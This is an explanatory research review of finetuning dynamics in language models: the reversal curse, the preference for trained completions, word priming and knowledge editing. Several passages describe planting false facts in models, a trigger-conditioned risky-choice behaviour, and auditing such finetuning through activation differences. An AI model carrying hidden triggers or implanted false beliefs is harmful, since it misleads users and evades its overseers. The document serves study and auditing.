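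As a made-up example with the celebrities, suppose that every hidden state has length 1, h(x) · h(x′) is 0.9 for any two different descriptions, and the learning rate is 1. Every name starts with a log-probability of −10.5 after every description, or about 1 in 36,000. A training step on "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is" then raises Uriah Hawthorne's logit by 1 after his own description and by 0.9 after Daphne Barrington's. Roughly speaking, 0.9 of the gain raises his name's baseline across all descriptions, and only 0.1 is specific to his own.

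The same step lowers the logit of Barrington's name by less than 0.0001, because the decrease is proportional to the name's already tiny probability. After five such steps, the model is about 90 times as likely to follow Barrington's description with Hawthorne's name as with hers, almost entirely because the logit of his name has risen.

The probability of Hawthorne's name can't keep rising indefinitely. Once the name is likely after other people's descriptions, training on those people lowers its probability again. Suppose each of 30 names is the target of one example, and the model gives every name a probability of 1/30 after every description. In one pass through the data, Hawthorne's example raises his name's baseline in proportion to 29/30, and each of the other 29 examples lowers it in proportion to 1/30. These changes cancel, so the baseline settles at the name's frequency in the training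 data.

After his own description, they don't quite cancel, because his example counts in full there and the others count for only 0.9. His lead over each of the other 29 names grows by about 0.1 per pass, so the model learns which name belongs to which trained description. This doesn't change the prediction after Barrington's description, because that description is equally similar to all the training prompts. Trained names can keep their lead there even when the model has learned every trained pair perfectly.

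### Does the calculation hold in real models?

Finetuning usually changes weights throughout the network, including those that determine the hidden states. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive a formula that covers all of them:

change in log-probabilities after x′ ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

G is the model's prediction on the training example minus the target, and determines the direction of the update. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much the two prompts' logits depend on the same weights in the same way. When training changes only the output weights, K reduces to h(x) · h(x′), applied to each token's logit separately.

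The formula is accurate only for one small step. To extend it to a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one prompt on others stays fairly stable. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) offers some support. It finetunes an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on financial sentiment analysis and compares the kernel before training with the kernel at intervals over 50 passes through the data. At reasonable training settings, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, stayed around 0.998 to 0.999. This may be weaker evidence than it looks, because if all the prompts in a dataset are alike, most of the kernel is a large common part, and the smaller parts that distinguish prompts could change a good deal without lowering the similarity much.

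Ren and Sutherland also measured the spread directly by finetuning Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples from a chat dataset. Every 25 updates, they checked the average log-probability of several kinds of answer to 500 of the training questions. An answer that had been trained for a different question became steadily more likely, although more slowly than the right answer. An equally irrelevant answer from the test set, which the models had never been trained on, became slightly more likely at first and then less likely.

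The calculation can explain both curves. Each training step slightly raises the probability of text similar to the target, but it also pushes down the probability of everything except the target, because probabilities add up to one. As the model learns its examples, the gains for similar text shrink until the downward push outweighs them, except for answers that training keeps raising directly after another prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why a finetuned model may answer one question with material from another. Their results are good evidence that training on an answer also makes it more likely after the wrong prompts. But the answers were whole chat responses, so the results don't show how large the effect is for a two-word name.

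Similarity between prompts should also matter. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) varied it in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* by teaching models the countries of invented places. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The paper treats the model as a memory that links each subject's hidden state to an answer, and its formula has the same form as the one above. Under this formula, learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the similarity between the two places' hidden states.

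The models learned all the new facts about a million invented places, whether the places had realistic names or codes. Accuracy on facts the models had known before finetuning fell by 39 percentage points from its peak with realistic names, but by no more than 4 points with codes. Kaplan and colleagues also made names of intermediate similarity by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with fragments of code. The table gives the results for 10,000 invented places, with similarity measured before finetuning.

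| Invented places | Cosine similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on old facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Codes | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The damage to the old facts rises with the similarity between the new prompts and the old ones, as the calculation predicts. But "every prompt" is too strong, because training on a million prompts with country names as their targets barely affected the old facts when the new prompts contained codes. A fall in accuracy also doesn't show which wrong answers replaced the right ones, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the role of similarity than for a preference for trained answers.

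### Answer frequencies come first

Most of the early fall in the loss can come from learning the list of answers, as in the toy village. With the made-up numbers above, a model that learns only that the next name is one of 30 equally common ones cuts its loss from 10.5 nats to the H(Y) floor of ln 30, or about 3.4 nats.

The shared part is also quicker to learn. With a similarity of 0.9, each early training step on a name raises its score after every description, and the extra increase after the right description is only a ninth as large. Most real names have several tokens, which widens the gap. Once the model has written "Uriah", it can predict "Hawthorne" without using the description, so if the first names are all different, only the first token of each name depends on the description.

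The optimal constant solution is the best prediction that ignores the input, which for a classifier means the frequencies of the labels. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck and Bauer (2024) prove that deep linear networks with bias terms (constants that each layer adds whatever the input) must learn this solution early in training. They also found this early phase in larger image classifiers and in human learners. The proof doesn't cover language models, which are far from linear.

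The closest evidence for language models comes from *How do language models learn facts?* (2025). Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained models on made-up individuals and tracked how well the models recalled each person's attributes. The models first learned the overall distribution of answers. Their performance then plateaued at the level expected of a model that had learned how common each answer is but nothing about particular people. They learned individual facts only after this plateau, which lasted longer when there were more individuals to learn.

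Zucchet and colleagues also examined attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words in the text. Early in training, attention went mainly to the words that specified the type of attribute, and little went to the person's name. At this stage, the model could distinguish a request for a birthplace from a request for an employer, but not one person from another. The circuits needed to recall facts about individuals formed during the plateau.

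These models learned from scratch, whereas Gemini had been through its original training and presumably had working circuits for recalling facts about people. It might have passed through the plateau quickly or skipped it. But finetuning can apparently also draw attention away from the subject of a question. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* proves that finetuning a one-layer transformer on little-known facts can lead it to attend to the type of question and neglect the particular person or thing. Finetuning on well-known facts has the opposite effect. The proof leads to the surprising prediction that finetuning on well-known facts is better even for improving answers about obscure ones, and tests with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B supported this.

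The order of learning can't by itself explain a failure at the end of training. By then GPT-3 had learned much more than which names were common, since it reached 96.7% on description-first people in the trained order. The order of learning still matters for Barrington because the model can learn the later pairs without undoing the early gain in trained names, as the calculation shows.

### The blind guess

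A network that has learned to do better than the constant prediction can still return to it on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions generally moved towards the best constant prediction.

Kang and colleagues trace this to the size of the hidden states. Unfamiliar inputs fit the network's weights less well, so their signal shrinks as it passes through the layers, and the bias terms then dominate the output. They found that these bias terms together produce roughly the optimal constant solution. There are exceptions, such as inputs designed to mislead the network. The explanation can't apply unchanged to a model like Llama 2, which has no bias terms in these layers and rescales its hidden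 states before predicting a token.

A description of Barrington isn't unusual text, though. It looks just like the training prompts, and only the facts needed to complete it are missing. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied this situation. They call a question unfamiliar if the model did badly on it before finetuning, when given a few worked examples in the prompt. Their hypothesis is that finetuning teaches the model one "blind guess" for all such questions:

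P_unf(y) = the P(y) that minimises Σ L(P(y), sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar training examples

Here, P(y) is a distribution over answers that can't depend on the question, sᵢ is the target answer or reward for example i, and L is the loss. With the usual finetuning loss, the best P(y) is the distribution of target answers among the unfamiliar examples. The model can answer familiar questions using links it already has between questions and answers. It has few such links for unfamiliar questions, so guessing answers in proportion to their frequency is an easy way to lower the loss.

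They tested this by finetuning Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar questions. In one version, the targets were spread evenly over the letters A to D. In the other, the targets for familiar questions were still spread evenly, but those for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both finetuned models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards 25% for each letter, and the second's moved towards half B and half C.

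If the second model had fallen back on the frequencies in its whole training set, it would have moved towards 37.5% for B, 37.5% for C and 12.5% for each of the other letters. The hypothesis instead predicts an even split between B and C, but the two patterns are fairly similar.

An experiment on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short written answers, distinguishes between them better. Kang and colleagues trained one model to give the true answer to every question, a second to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions, and a third to answer "I don't know" just as often but regardless of whether the question was familiar. The table shows how the models answered as the test questions became less familiar.

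| Targets in training | Behaviour on less familiar questions |
|---|---|
| True answers throughout | More wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions | More "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" just as often, regardless of familiarity | No change with familiarity |

"I don't know" was equally common as a target in the last two rows, so its overall frequency can't explain why the two models behaved differently. The default followed the targets of the unfamiliar examples, so relabelling those examples might be a remedy. It therefore isn't a single baseline for the whole training set. The model still uses the prompt to distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and its guess ignores what the prompt says only when the input is unfamiliar.

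The hypothesis also correctly predicted what happens in reinforcement learning, where the model tries answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. Right answers earned 2 points and wrong answers lost 3. When declining to answer also lost 3, the best strategy that ignored the question was to guess, since a random choice among four letters loses only 1.75 points on average. When declining scored 0, the best such strategy was to decline. On unfamiliar MMLU and TriviaQA questions, the models increasingly guessed under the first rule and declined under the second. The default is therefore the single response that scores best under the training objective, which is the most common target text only if training rewards the model for reproducing targets.

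In the MMLU tests, "unfamiliar" covered any question on which the original model gave the right answer a probability below about 70%, so it included questions the model partly knew. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis describes completely unfamiliar questions and that partly familiar ones need a more detailed account. The TriviaQA results show that wrong answers became more common when the targets were true answers, but not whether those wrong answers were names and titles from the training set.

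Everyone in the celebrity data is invented, so all the training facts were unfamiliar to Gemini. The hypothesis therefore predicts that, after a description, Gemini will default to the distribution of names that followed descriptions in training. That distribution does not include Barrington's name.

### A constant shift inside the model

If finetuning raises some completions after many prompts, it might do so by adding the same thing to the model's internal state each time. Suppose finetuning adds a fixed vector c, a list of numbers that doesn't depend on the prompt, to the final hidden state. A token's logit becomes

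w_y · (h(x) + c) = w_y · h(x) + w_y · c

The extra term, w_y · c, raises or lowers the token's logit by the same amount for every prompt.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for such a shift in 33 models finetuned for narrow purposes, 20 of them on documents containing false facts. They ran each model and its original version on ordinary web text, then averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer hidden states over the first five tokens. When they translated this average into words, it often revealed the subject of the finetuning. An AI agent with access to these results identified the broad purpose of the finetuning for 91% of the models. The best agent without access identified it for 39%, even after 50 exchanges with the models.

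They also magnified the average difference and added it to the hidden states while the models answered unrelated requests. A model finetuned on false facts about baking produced text about cake when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The magnification matters because the shift at its natural size is evidently much weaker and might not change an answer.

Minder and colleagues also removed the shift by replacing the part of the hidden state that lay along the average difference with the original model's value. Loss on the finetuning data rose in all three models they tested, so the shift had been lowering it. On ordinary text, loss fell in two of the models, which means the shift had made their predictions worse there. In the third, a Gemma model, replacing almost any part of the hidden state caused some damage, which made the result hard to interpret. These findings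 fit the idea that the model lowers its loss by always encoding what the training examples have in common. The shift was much weaker when the training data included unrelated text, and broad finetuning for chat produced little or no shift.

Wang, Engels and colleagues found something similar in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), which studies cases where finetuning generalises surprisingly well. Their tasks include learning what meaningless function names (from *Connecting the Dots*) or invented codenames for real cities stand for, and learning to choose risky or safe options. They finetuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. They compared what the additional weights contributed at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For all the tasks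 compared, the contributions almost always lay along the same line (absolute cosine similarity close to 1). A single fixed vector, trained in place of the LoRA weights, could often match or beat them on new questions.

Absolute cosine similarity ignores size and sign, so these contributions could still have varied with the text. For the functions and cities, Wang and colleagues also added their trained vectors only at the codename, so the change depended on the prompt. In another task, the model had to choose risky options only when a trigger was present. A fixed vector, added whether or not the trigger was there, achieved this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. A constant shift in a middle layer can change the output differently for different prompts, because later layers can combine it with the rest of the prompt. Only a shift in the final hidden state has the simple effect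 in the equation above.

Fixed vectors can also greatly improve performance on tasks that the original model could nearly do already. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), they matched full finetuning on most mathematics tests, and LoRA usually closed the remaining gaps. The paper's working assumption is that such a vector can only amplify features that the model already has. If so, a vector could make the model more likely to produce certain names in general, but it could not teach 60 new links between names and descriptions, because the original model has no features for them.

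### What carries over to the celebrities

None of these studies used the celebrity data, and nobody has published Gemini's hidden states for the descriptions. It is therefore an inference that the descriptions have similar hidden states, that training on one description made its name more likely after the others, and that a constant shift contributed. Studies found each of these effects separately in other models. The only direct evidence from the celebrity experiments is the near-zero score, the preference Lampinen and colleagues report, and the GPT-3 log-probabilities.

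The GPT-3 figures fit poorly with the simplest version of the calculation. Five steps put Hawthorne's name 4.5 nats ahead of Barrington's after her description, but in GPT-3 the random names led the right ones by only about half a nat.

The choice of loss could explain why Gemini prefers trained completions more strongly than GPT-3 does. GPT-3's loss probably covered the whole text. If so, training on openings such as "Ever heard of" would also make Barrington's name likelier after descriptions, to the extent that the hidden states are similar. If that similarity were 0.7, five steps would raise her name's score after her description by 3.5 nats, cutting Hawthorne's lead from 4.5 nats to 1. Completion-only loss wouldn't raise her name's score this way, so the trained names would keep their full lead. This would fit Gemini if its loss, which is still unknown, covered only the completions.

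Finetuning an open model on the celebrity data, once with each loss, could settle much of this. One could measure how similar the hidden states are after openings and after descriptions, and track every name's log-probability after every description during training. If the calculation is right, the log-probabilities of the trained names should rise together after Barrington's description, and the lead should be larger with completion-only loss.

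In the calculation, Barrington's description gives her own name no particular boost, because no training example has her name as the target after her description. Training adds copies of the hidden states that come before her name to the name's output weights, and these states come from openings that contain nothing about the film. A large enough boost from the description would make the lead matter less.

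## Why does a description fail to bring back the right name?

Barrington's description does not make her name much more likely, even though the model was trained repeatedly on sentences describing her as the director of "A Journey Through Time". Her name always comes first in those sentences, so the model is never trained to predict it from the description.

Berglund and colleagues suggest that a training step on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A so that it carries information about B. It would make sense for the same step to add information about A to the representation of B, but the loss doesn't reward this. They call the update "myopic" because it depends only on how well the model predicts B from A, even if the model will later need to predict A from B.

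In a footnote, they allow that a model trained on many facts in both orders could in principle learn to store every new fact symmetrically. In GPT-3, training on the group of facts given in both orders didn't have this effect.

### A matrix with two facts

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* proves a theorem of this kind for a tiny transformer. The model learns facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob" and then has to name Bob's wife. Each prompt consists of a person and a relation, and the answer is another person. The proof makes some strong simplifying assumptions:

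- The model has one layer, and its attention never changes, so the person and the relation always count equally.
- The embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, don't change either. Each person's embedding has nothing in common with anyone else's.
- The embedding of "wife" is the exact negative of the embedding of "husband".

Everything the model learns is then in one matrix, which gives how much each prompt token adds to the score of each possible answer. Many matrices would fit the training facts, but over a long training run, gradient descent tends towards the smallest one that scores every right answer above its rivals by a set margin. Size here means the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, and minimising it favours matrices made of few independent patterns. The theorem assumes that this smallest matrix is unique.

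For two couples (Alice and Bob, Carol and Dan), the formulas in the proof give the matrix below, with every entry multiplied by 12 to remove the fractions. The columns are tokens in the prompt and the rows are possible answers.

| Answer | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan | "husband" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Carol | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Bob | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
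| Dan | −5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The scores for the answers to "Alice's husband" are the sum of the Alice column and the "husband" column. (The attention also halves every score, which doesn't affect their order.) Bob gets 9 and everyone else gets −3. Because "wife" is the negative of "husband", the scores for "Bob's wife" are the Bob column minus the "husband" column. Alice and Carol both get 2, and Bob and Dan both get −2.

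The model's output narrows the answer to the women but doesn't single out the right one. The information needed to do that would have to be in the upper right of the matrix, where the men's columns meet the women's rows, but this block contains only zeros. Training fills the lower left, where the women's columns meet the men's rows, because every training example has a woman in the prompt and a man as the target. Filling the upper right would make the matrix larger without improving any training prediction. The theorem shows that the right answer ties with the other women for any number of couples.

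Bob's name therefore has no association with Alice's, as defined by the equation that splits a score into baseline and association. But a tie gives a score at chance, not near zero, and the theorem also doesn't imply a preference for trained answers. Bob and Dan are the only targets in training, but they come last on the reverse question because "wife" lowers the scores that "husband" raises.

The celebrity data differs because it includes other people whose names do follow descriptions. Adding "Eric's wife is Fiona" to the training set would be the equivalent here, and it should raise Fiona's score after "wife" in general. Since "Bob" doesn't raise Alice's score, the model would then probably answer "Fiona" when asked who Bob's wife is.

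### From one layer to a real model

An earlier proof in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* suggests why the both-order group didn't help. The simplest model it analyzes is trained on both orders of every pair except one, which appears in only one order. Training on that pair raises the score of its second token after its first, but not the score of the first after the second. Training on the other pairs doesn't raise that second score either, because their embeddings are almost perpendicular to those of this pair.

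The training loss can then get arbitrarily close to zero while the probability of the correct reverse answer stays below 2/m, where m is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A uniform random guess would give that answer a probability of 1/m. The proof also covers finetuning if the model initially gives the new answers a probability of roughly 1/m.

Both proofs assume that tokens have almost nothing in common. In a real model, names share fragments, there are dozens of layers, and pretraining has already linked many representations. The identity-bridge paper finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 random pairings of real names. Training loss fell to zero, but reverse accuracy stayed near zero. This agrees with the theorem, since a tie among 100 names would give about 1% accuracy, but most other explanations of the reversal failure predict a similar result. The paper compares the learned weights with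 the theorem only for its one-layer model, where they match.

A one-layer model can hold reverse facts, so the zeros come from what training rewards. The same paper proves that the empty block fills up if the training data also includes sentences that link each name to itself.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes failure on the reversal test to word order, rather than to the model not understanding that "wife" is the inverse of "husband". It separates the two explanations in controlled experiments. When training included both orders, forward and reverse accuracy were nearly identical.

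### Practice at predicting the name

If models lack practice at predicting names from descriptions, giving them that practice should help. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested two training methods that do this by hiding words. BERT-Large, an older Google model with 340 million parameters, fills in gaps using the words on both sides. Gemma-3 4B reads only from left to right, so its training text, unlike the test prompts, gave each sentence twice, first with random gaps and then in full. They computed the loss only on the full version. When a gap covers Barrington's name, Gemma has to predict "Daphne Barrington" at the start of the full sentence, and only the description in the gapped version shows whose name belongs there.

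The table shows accuracy on reverse questions about facts that appeared in only one order in the training data. In the last column, the gaps never covered the first item in the sentence, which is the name in the celebrity data.

| Dataset | Filling gaps from both sides | Left to right, after a gapped copy | First item never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
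| Invented celebrities | 86.4% (BERT-Large) | 45.0% (Gemma-3 4B) | 0% |

The two models also differ in size, design and original training, so the difference between 86.4% and 45.0% doesn't show that filling gaps from both sides is the better method. The fall to 0% is more informative. For Gemma, the name was still a target because the loss covered the full sentence, but the gapped copy just before that sentence always contained the name, so the model could copy it. A name can therefore be a target many times without the model learning to give it in answer to a description, because the model has to be trained to predict the name from the description.

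This supports reading "targets" in Lampinen and colleagues' explanation in the narrower sense, as names that Gemini learned to produce after a description.

In another experiment, Coda-Forno and colleagues hid the first item and the relation during training but always left the second item visible. The model learned to use the second item as a clue but not to produce it, so it scored 0% when it had to complete the fact in its original order. The researchers suggest that completion-only loss can have a similar effect on words that appear only in prompts.

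The successful models had learned more than an association between two items. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". A model that had only linked the two words might have given that false answer.

### One entry or two

A model that passes the reversal test after this training might store each fact once and retrieve it in either direction, or it might store the two directions separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues favour separate storage. They compared the internal states from which a model predicts the answer to a fact and to its reverse, averaging over 20 facts, and found that the two states were far apart with both training methods.

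The researchers also looked for a standard operation that reverses a fact. If there were one, the difference between the states for a fact and its reverse might have a recognisable direction. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish these differences from those between a fact and some other fact. After left-to-right training with gapped copies, the probe could not distinguish reversals from unrelated facts. After gap-filling from both sides, it mostly could not distinguish reversals from other facts about the same subject.

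This is suggestive, but it doesn't settle how the model stores facts. The states come from just before the model answers, and a fact and its reverse have different words as answers, so the states would probably differ even if both answers came from a single stored fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that the probe could miss a non-linear connection. Their paper also gives conflicting accounts of which training method groups facts more strongly by subject, so the finer details of the comparison are hard to rely on.

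What counts as a separate entry also needs some care. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, study models that write text by filling gaps in any order. In their one-layer version, the support that a description B gives to a name A is a product:

support for A = α × Y(A, B)

Unlike the attention weight, α, the stored quantity, Y(A, B), does not depend on where the two items are in the sentence. Training a model to fill the gap in "___ is B" raises Y(A, B), which the model also uses to complete "B is ___". Training on name-first sentences with the name hidden can therefore improve the model's answers to questions that put the description first.

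The formula uses Y(B, A) for predicting the description from the name and Y(A, B) for predicting the name from the description. They differ in which item is used to predict the other, not in which comes first on the page. In ordinary left-to-right training on name-first sentences, the model never practises Y(A, B), because it predicts the name before it reaches the description.

The analysis assumes that a word's position affects attention but not the information retrieved from that word. This is true of the position encoding in most current models but not in BERT, so the theory doesn't strictly cover the 86.4% result. However, Jeon and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism in two large models, LLaDA and Dream.

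### Showing the model the names

Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice results seem at first to show that descriptions bring back names. The table gives their scores for Llama-3-8B, which was trained on both groups with ordinary next-token prediction.

| Group in training | Question | Open question | Four options listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-first | Name given, description wanted | 94.4% | 71.8% |
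| Name-first | Description given, name wanted | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description-first | Name given, description wanted | 4.9% | 28.1% |
| Description-first | Description given, name wanted | 86.1% | 31.4% |

Listing the options raised the score for naming name-first people from 2.7% to 78.3%. For description-first people, it lowered the score from 86.1% to 31.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four names. Two models with 70 billion parameters scored about 27% on the same questions.

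Lin and colleagues propose that models recall facts about people by starting from their names. If a question lists Daphne Barrington as an option, the model can go from her name to her description, as it did in training, and check it against the one in the question. This fails for Uriah Hawthorne because his name always came at the end of his training sentences, so the model can't recall his description from it. An open question about Hawthorne contains no names, so the model goes from the description to the name, as it learned to. Listing the options apparently makes the model start from the names instead, even though it could have answered from the description.

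If this is right, the model uses a forward link from each name and then compares descriptions, so the 78.3% is not evidence of reverse recall.

To test the idea, Lin and colleagues asked four finetuned models to write the most relevant fact before choosing an option. When the question gave the description of a name-first person, the fact they wrote had a name as its subject 82% to 97% of the time. In one answer about a description-first person, Llama-2-13B wrote that Xavier Pendleton composed "Abyssal Melodies" and chose him over Hawthorne.

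But how a model phrases a fact is weak evidence of how it found the fact. English sentences about people usually start with a name. Lin and colleagues found that the name was the subject in 76.9% of the Wikipedia sentences they checked that contained one. They suspect that this imbalance led the models to start from names when recalling facts, but it could equally have affected only how the models write.

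The scores after this written step also fit the account less well than the paper suggests. If models already start from names, writing the recalled fact down shouldn't do much harm. Yet accuracy at naming name-first people fell in all four models, from 72.3% to 33.0% in Vicuna-13B. For description-first people it rose in all four, reaching between 42% and 48% in three. The gap between the two groups shrank from 38 to 48 percentage points before the step to 5 to 14 after it.

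Lin and colleagues found better evidence inside the models by estimating how strongly attention to each part of the question affected the answer. In the middle and later layers of two Llama-2 models, names had more effect than descriptions, both when the question gave one name and when it listed several. Accuracy on description-first people also stayed near chance when training on that group lasted 20 passes through the data instead of 3. Invented novels with titles and plots produced the same pattern.

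Unlike Gemini's test, this one listed the names and took them all from one group. Matching the options by group would by itself bring the score only to 25%, so the other 53 points must come from what Llama-3-8B learned about the individuals. Listing the names lets the model use that information in the forward direction, which Gemini's test didn't allow. The 78.3% therefore doesn't imply that Barrington's description made Gemini any more likely to produce her name.

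### Absent, or hard to retrieve?

Lin and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but are poor at backward recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent support for this view. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, counting a fact as encoded if the model could usually produce the later part of it when given the preceding text from the article. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But without thinking (intermediate reasoning before the answer), they could not reliably recall 25% to 33% of them.

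The models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, except when the questions were multiple-choice. Thinking let models recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't otherwise recall, and it helped most with hard cases such as obscure facts and reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues infer that models fail on reverse questions because they can't recall the facts, not because they lack them.

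Much of this follows from how they define an encoded fact. They test recall in the original order, so a model with a perfect forward link and no reverse link would count as having encoded the fact, and its failure on the reverse question would count as a failure of recall. Their multiple-choice questions list the options, so a model can use the forward link there too, starting from each option.

Thinking could help in the same way. A model asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club can list likely bands and recall where each one started. Facts on Wikipedia may also appear in the opposite order elsewhere in a model's training data, which can't happen with facts about the invented celebrities.

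These findings leave two possible explanations for the celebrity results. The first is that finetuning creates no useful link from description to name. The one-layer proofs predict this, and the fall to 0% in Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiment supports it, as does the finding that GPT-3 gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. The second is that the link exists but is too weak to affect an answer without some help from the prompt. The GPT-3 comparison can't rule this out because it didn't measure each name's baseline probability.

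The first reading is better supported for facts that a model has seen in only one order. A forward link can also explain every result that seems to reveal hidden reverse knowledge, as long as the model is given the right name or produces it itself. The model has still learned who Barrington is, and can often say so when given her name.

A model that could think before answering might therefore still find her by going through the names it knows and recalling what each person did. Gemini's test didn't allow this, because it measured the probability of each name immediately after the description.

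## How far do trained completions spread to unrelated questions?

The celebrity tests only use prompts that call for a name, in sentences much like the training ones, so they can't show whether a finetuned model would also give Uriah Hawthorne's name when the prompt calls for a date or a colour. Other experiments test this more directly by teaching a model one new thing and then asking it questions whose answers shouldn't change.

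### One colour word

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, call the spread of a newly learned word to unrelated prompts "priming". To measure it, they built Outlandish, a dataset of 1,320 short texts generated with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each text contains one of 12 keywords, which come from four themes:

- colours: mauve, vermilion, purple
- places: Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada
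- jobs: nutritionist, electrician, teacher
- foods: ramen, haggis, spaghetti

Each keyword has 110 texts, ten in each of 11 categories that range from true facts through tall stories and falsehoods to scrambled words.

In most of their experiments, Sun and colleagues taught a model a single text. They trained the model on ordinary instructions or on Wikipedia, and for 20 to 40 consecutive batches they replaced one of the eight examples in each batch with the text. They then gave the model prompts on the keyword's theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is".

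One of the texts is about hurricanes and ends by linking joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, the model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. It sometimes kept its old answer alongside the new one. In one sample, its answer for polluted water was "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

The paper defines two scores:

priming score = average over themed prompts t of P_after(keyword | t) / P_before(keyword | t)

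memorisation score = P_after(keyword | c) / P_before(keyword | c)

Here, c is the part of the training text before the keyword, and "before" and "after" refer to training. The priming score roughly measures how much the keyword's baseline has risen, but only across prompts on one theme.

Because the score is a ratio, it can be high even if the keyword remains unlikely. If the keyword's probability rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, the score is 100, but the model will still hardly ever write it. Sun and colleagues checked for this by sampling ten tokens after each prompt and found that the keyword appeared more often.

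### Surprising words spread furthest

Of eight measurements taken before training, the best predictor of priming was the keyword's probability in its own text. Texts tended to cause priming when this probability was below about 0.001, and caused very little when it was higher. The pattern held in two sizes of Google's PaLM-2, in FLAN (a version of PaLM-2 finetuned to follow instructions), in Gemma-2b and in Llama-7b. When one batch in every 20 contained the text, three presentations were enough to cause priming.

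The design makes this fairly convincing. All 110 texts for a keyword share the same test prompts and starting model, so P_before is the same for each. Differences in their priming scores must come from what the model learned from the texts. When the researchers reworded the worst texts to make the keyword less surprising, priming also fell, which suggests surprise was a cause of the priming.

The earlier account of training steps may explain this. To become almost certain, a word that starts with a probability of one in 100,000 has to gain about 11.5 nats of log-probability, while one that starts at one in ten needs only 2.3. If a fixed share of the gain carries over to prompts with similar hidden states, the initially less likely word will spread further.

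If this explanation is right, priming should also grow in step with memorisation during training. Over the first five training steps, it did so in PaLM-2 but not in Llama-7b or Gemma-2b, so the simple calculation is evidently incomplete. Sun and colleagues say they do not yet understand the mechanism.

The spread also has limits. After learning a text about vermilion, a model was much less likely to produce the word in response to prompts about countries or jobs than to prompts about colours, although the text still had some effect on those responses. When a model learned two texts from different themes at once, each caused as much priming as it did alone.

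An earlier, smaller study from the same laboratory, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024), taught PaLM-8B that mammals came to Earth 79 million years ago. The model then answered 79 when asked how fast mammals run and how far they travelled. These questions share a subject and a type of answer with the training text, so the example can't show which mattered. The vermilion example is clearer because its training text, about hurricanes and joy, is unrelated to sand.

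The earlier study compared each false text with two other versions, a mundane one in which the keywords made sense and a jumbled one with the words in random order. Both contained the same keywords as the original but caused significantly less priming. How far a word spreads therefore depends on more than how often the model has been trained to produce it.

### One edited fact, four kinds of question

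Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer, called the edit target, to one factual question. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of replacing Bill Gates with Steve Jobs as the founder of Microsoft. The question is whether the edited model also answers "Steve Jobs" to other questions where that is wrong.

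Their benchmark, EVOKE, has 1,489 edits and four tests of this kind:

- **Distracting prefix:** "Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon?"
- **Multi-hop question**, which combines the new fact with another: "Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend?"
- **Same subject:** "When was Microsoft founded?"
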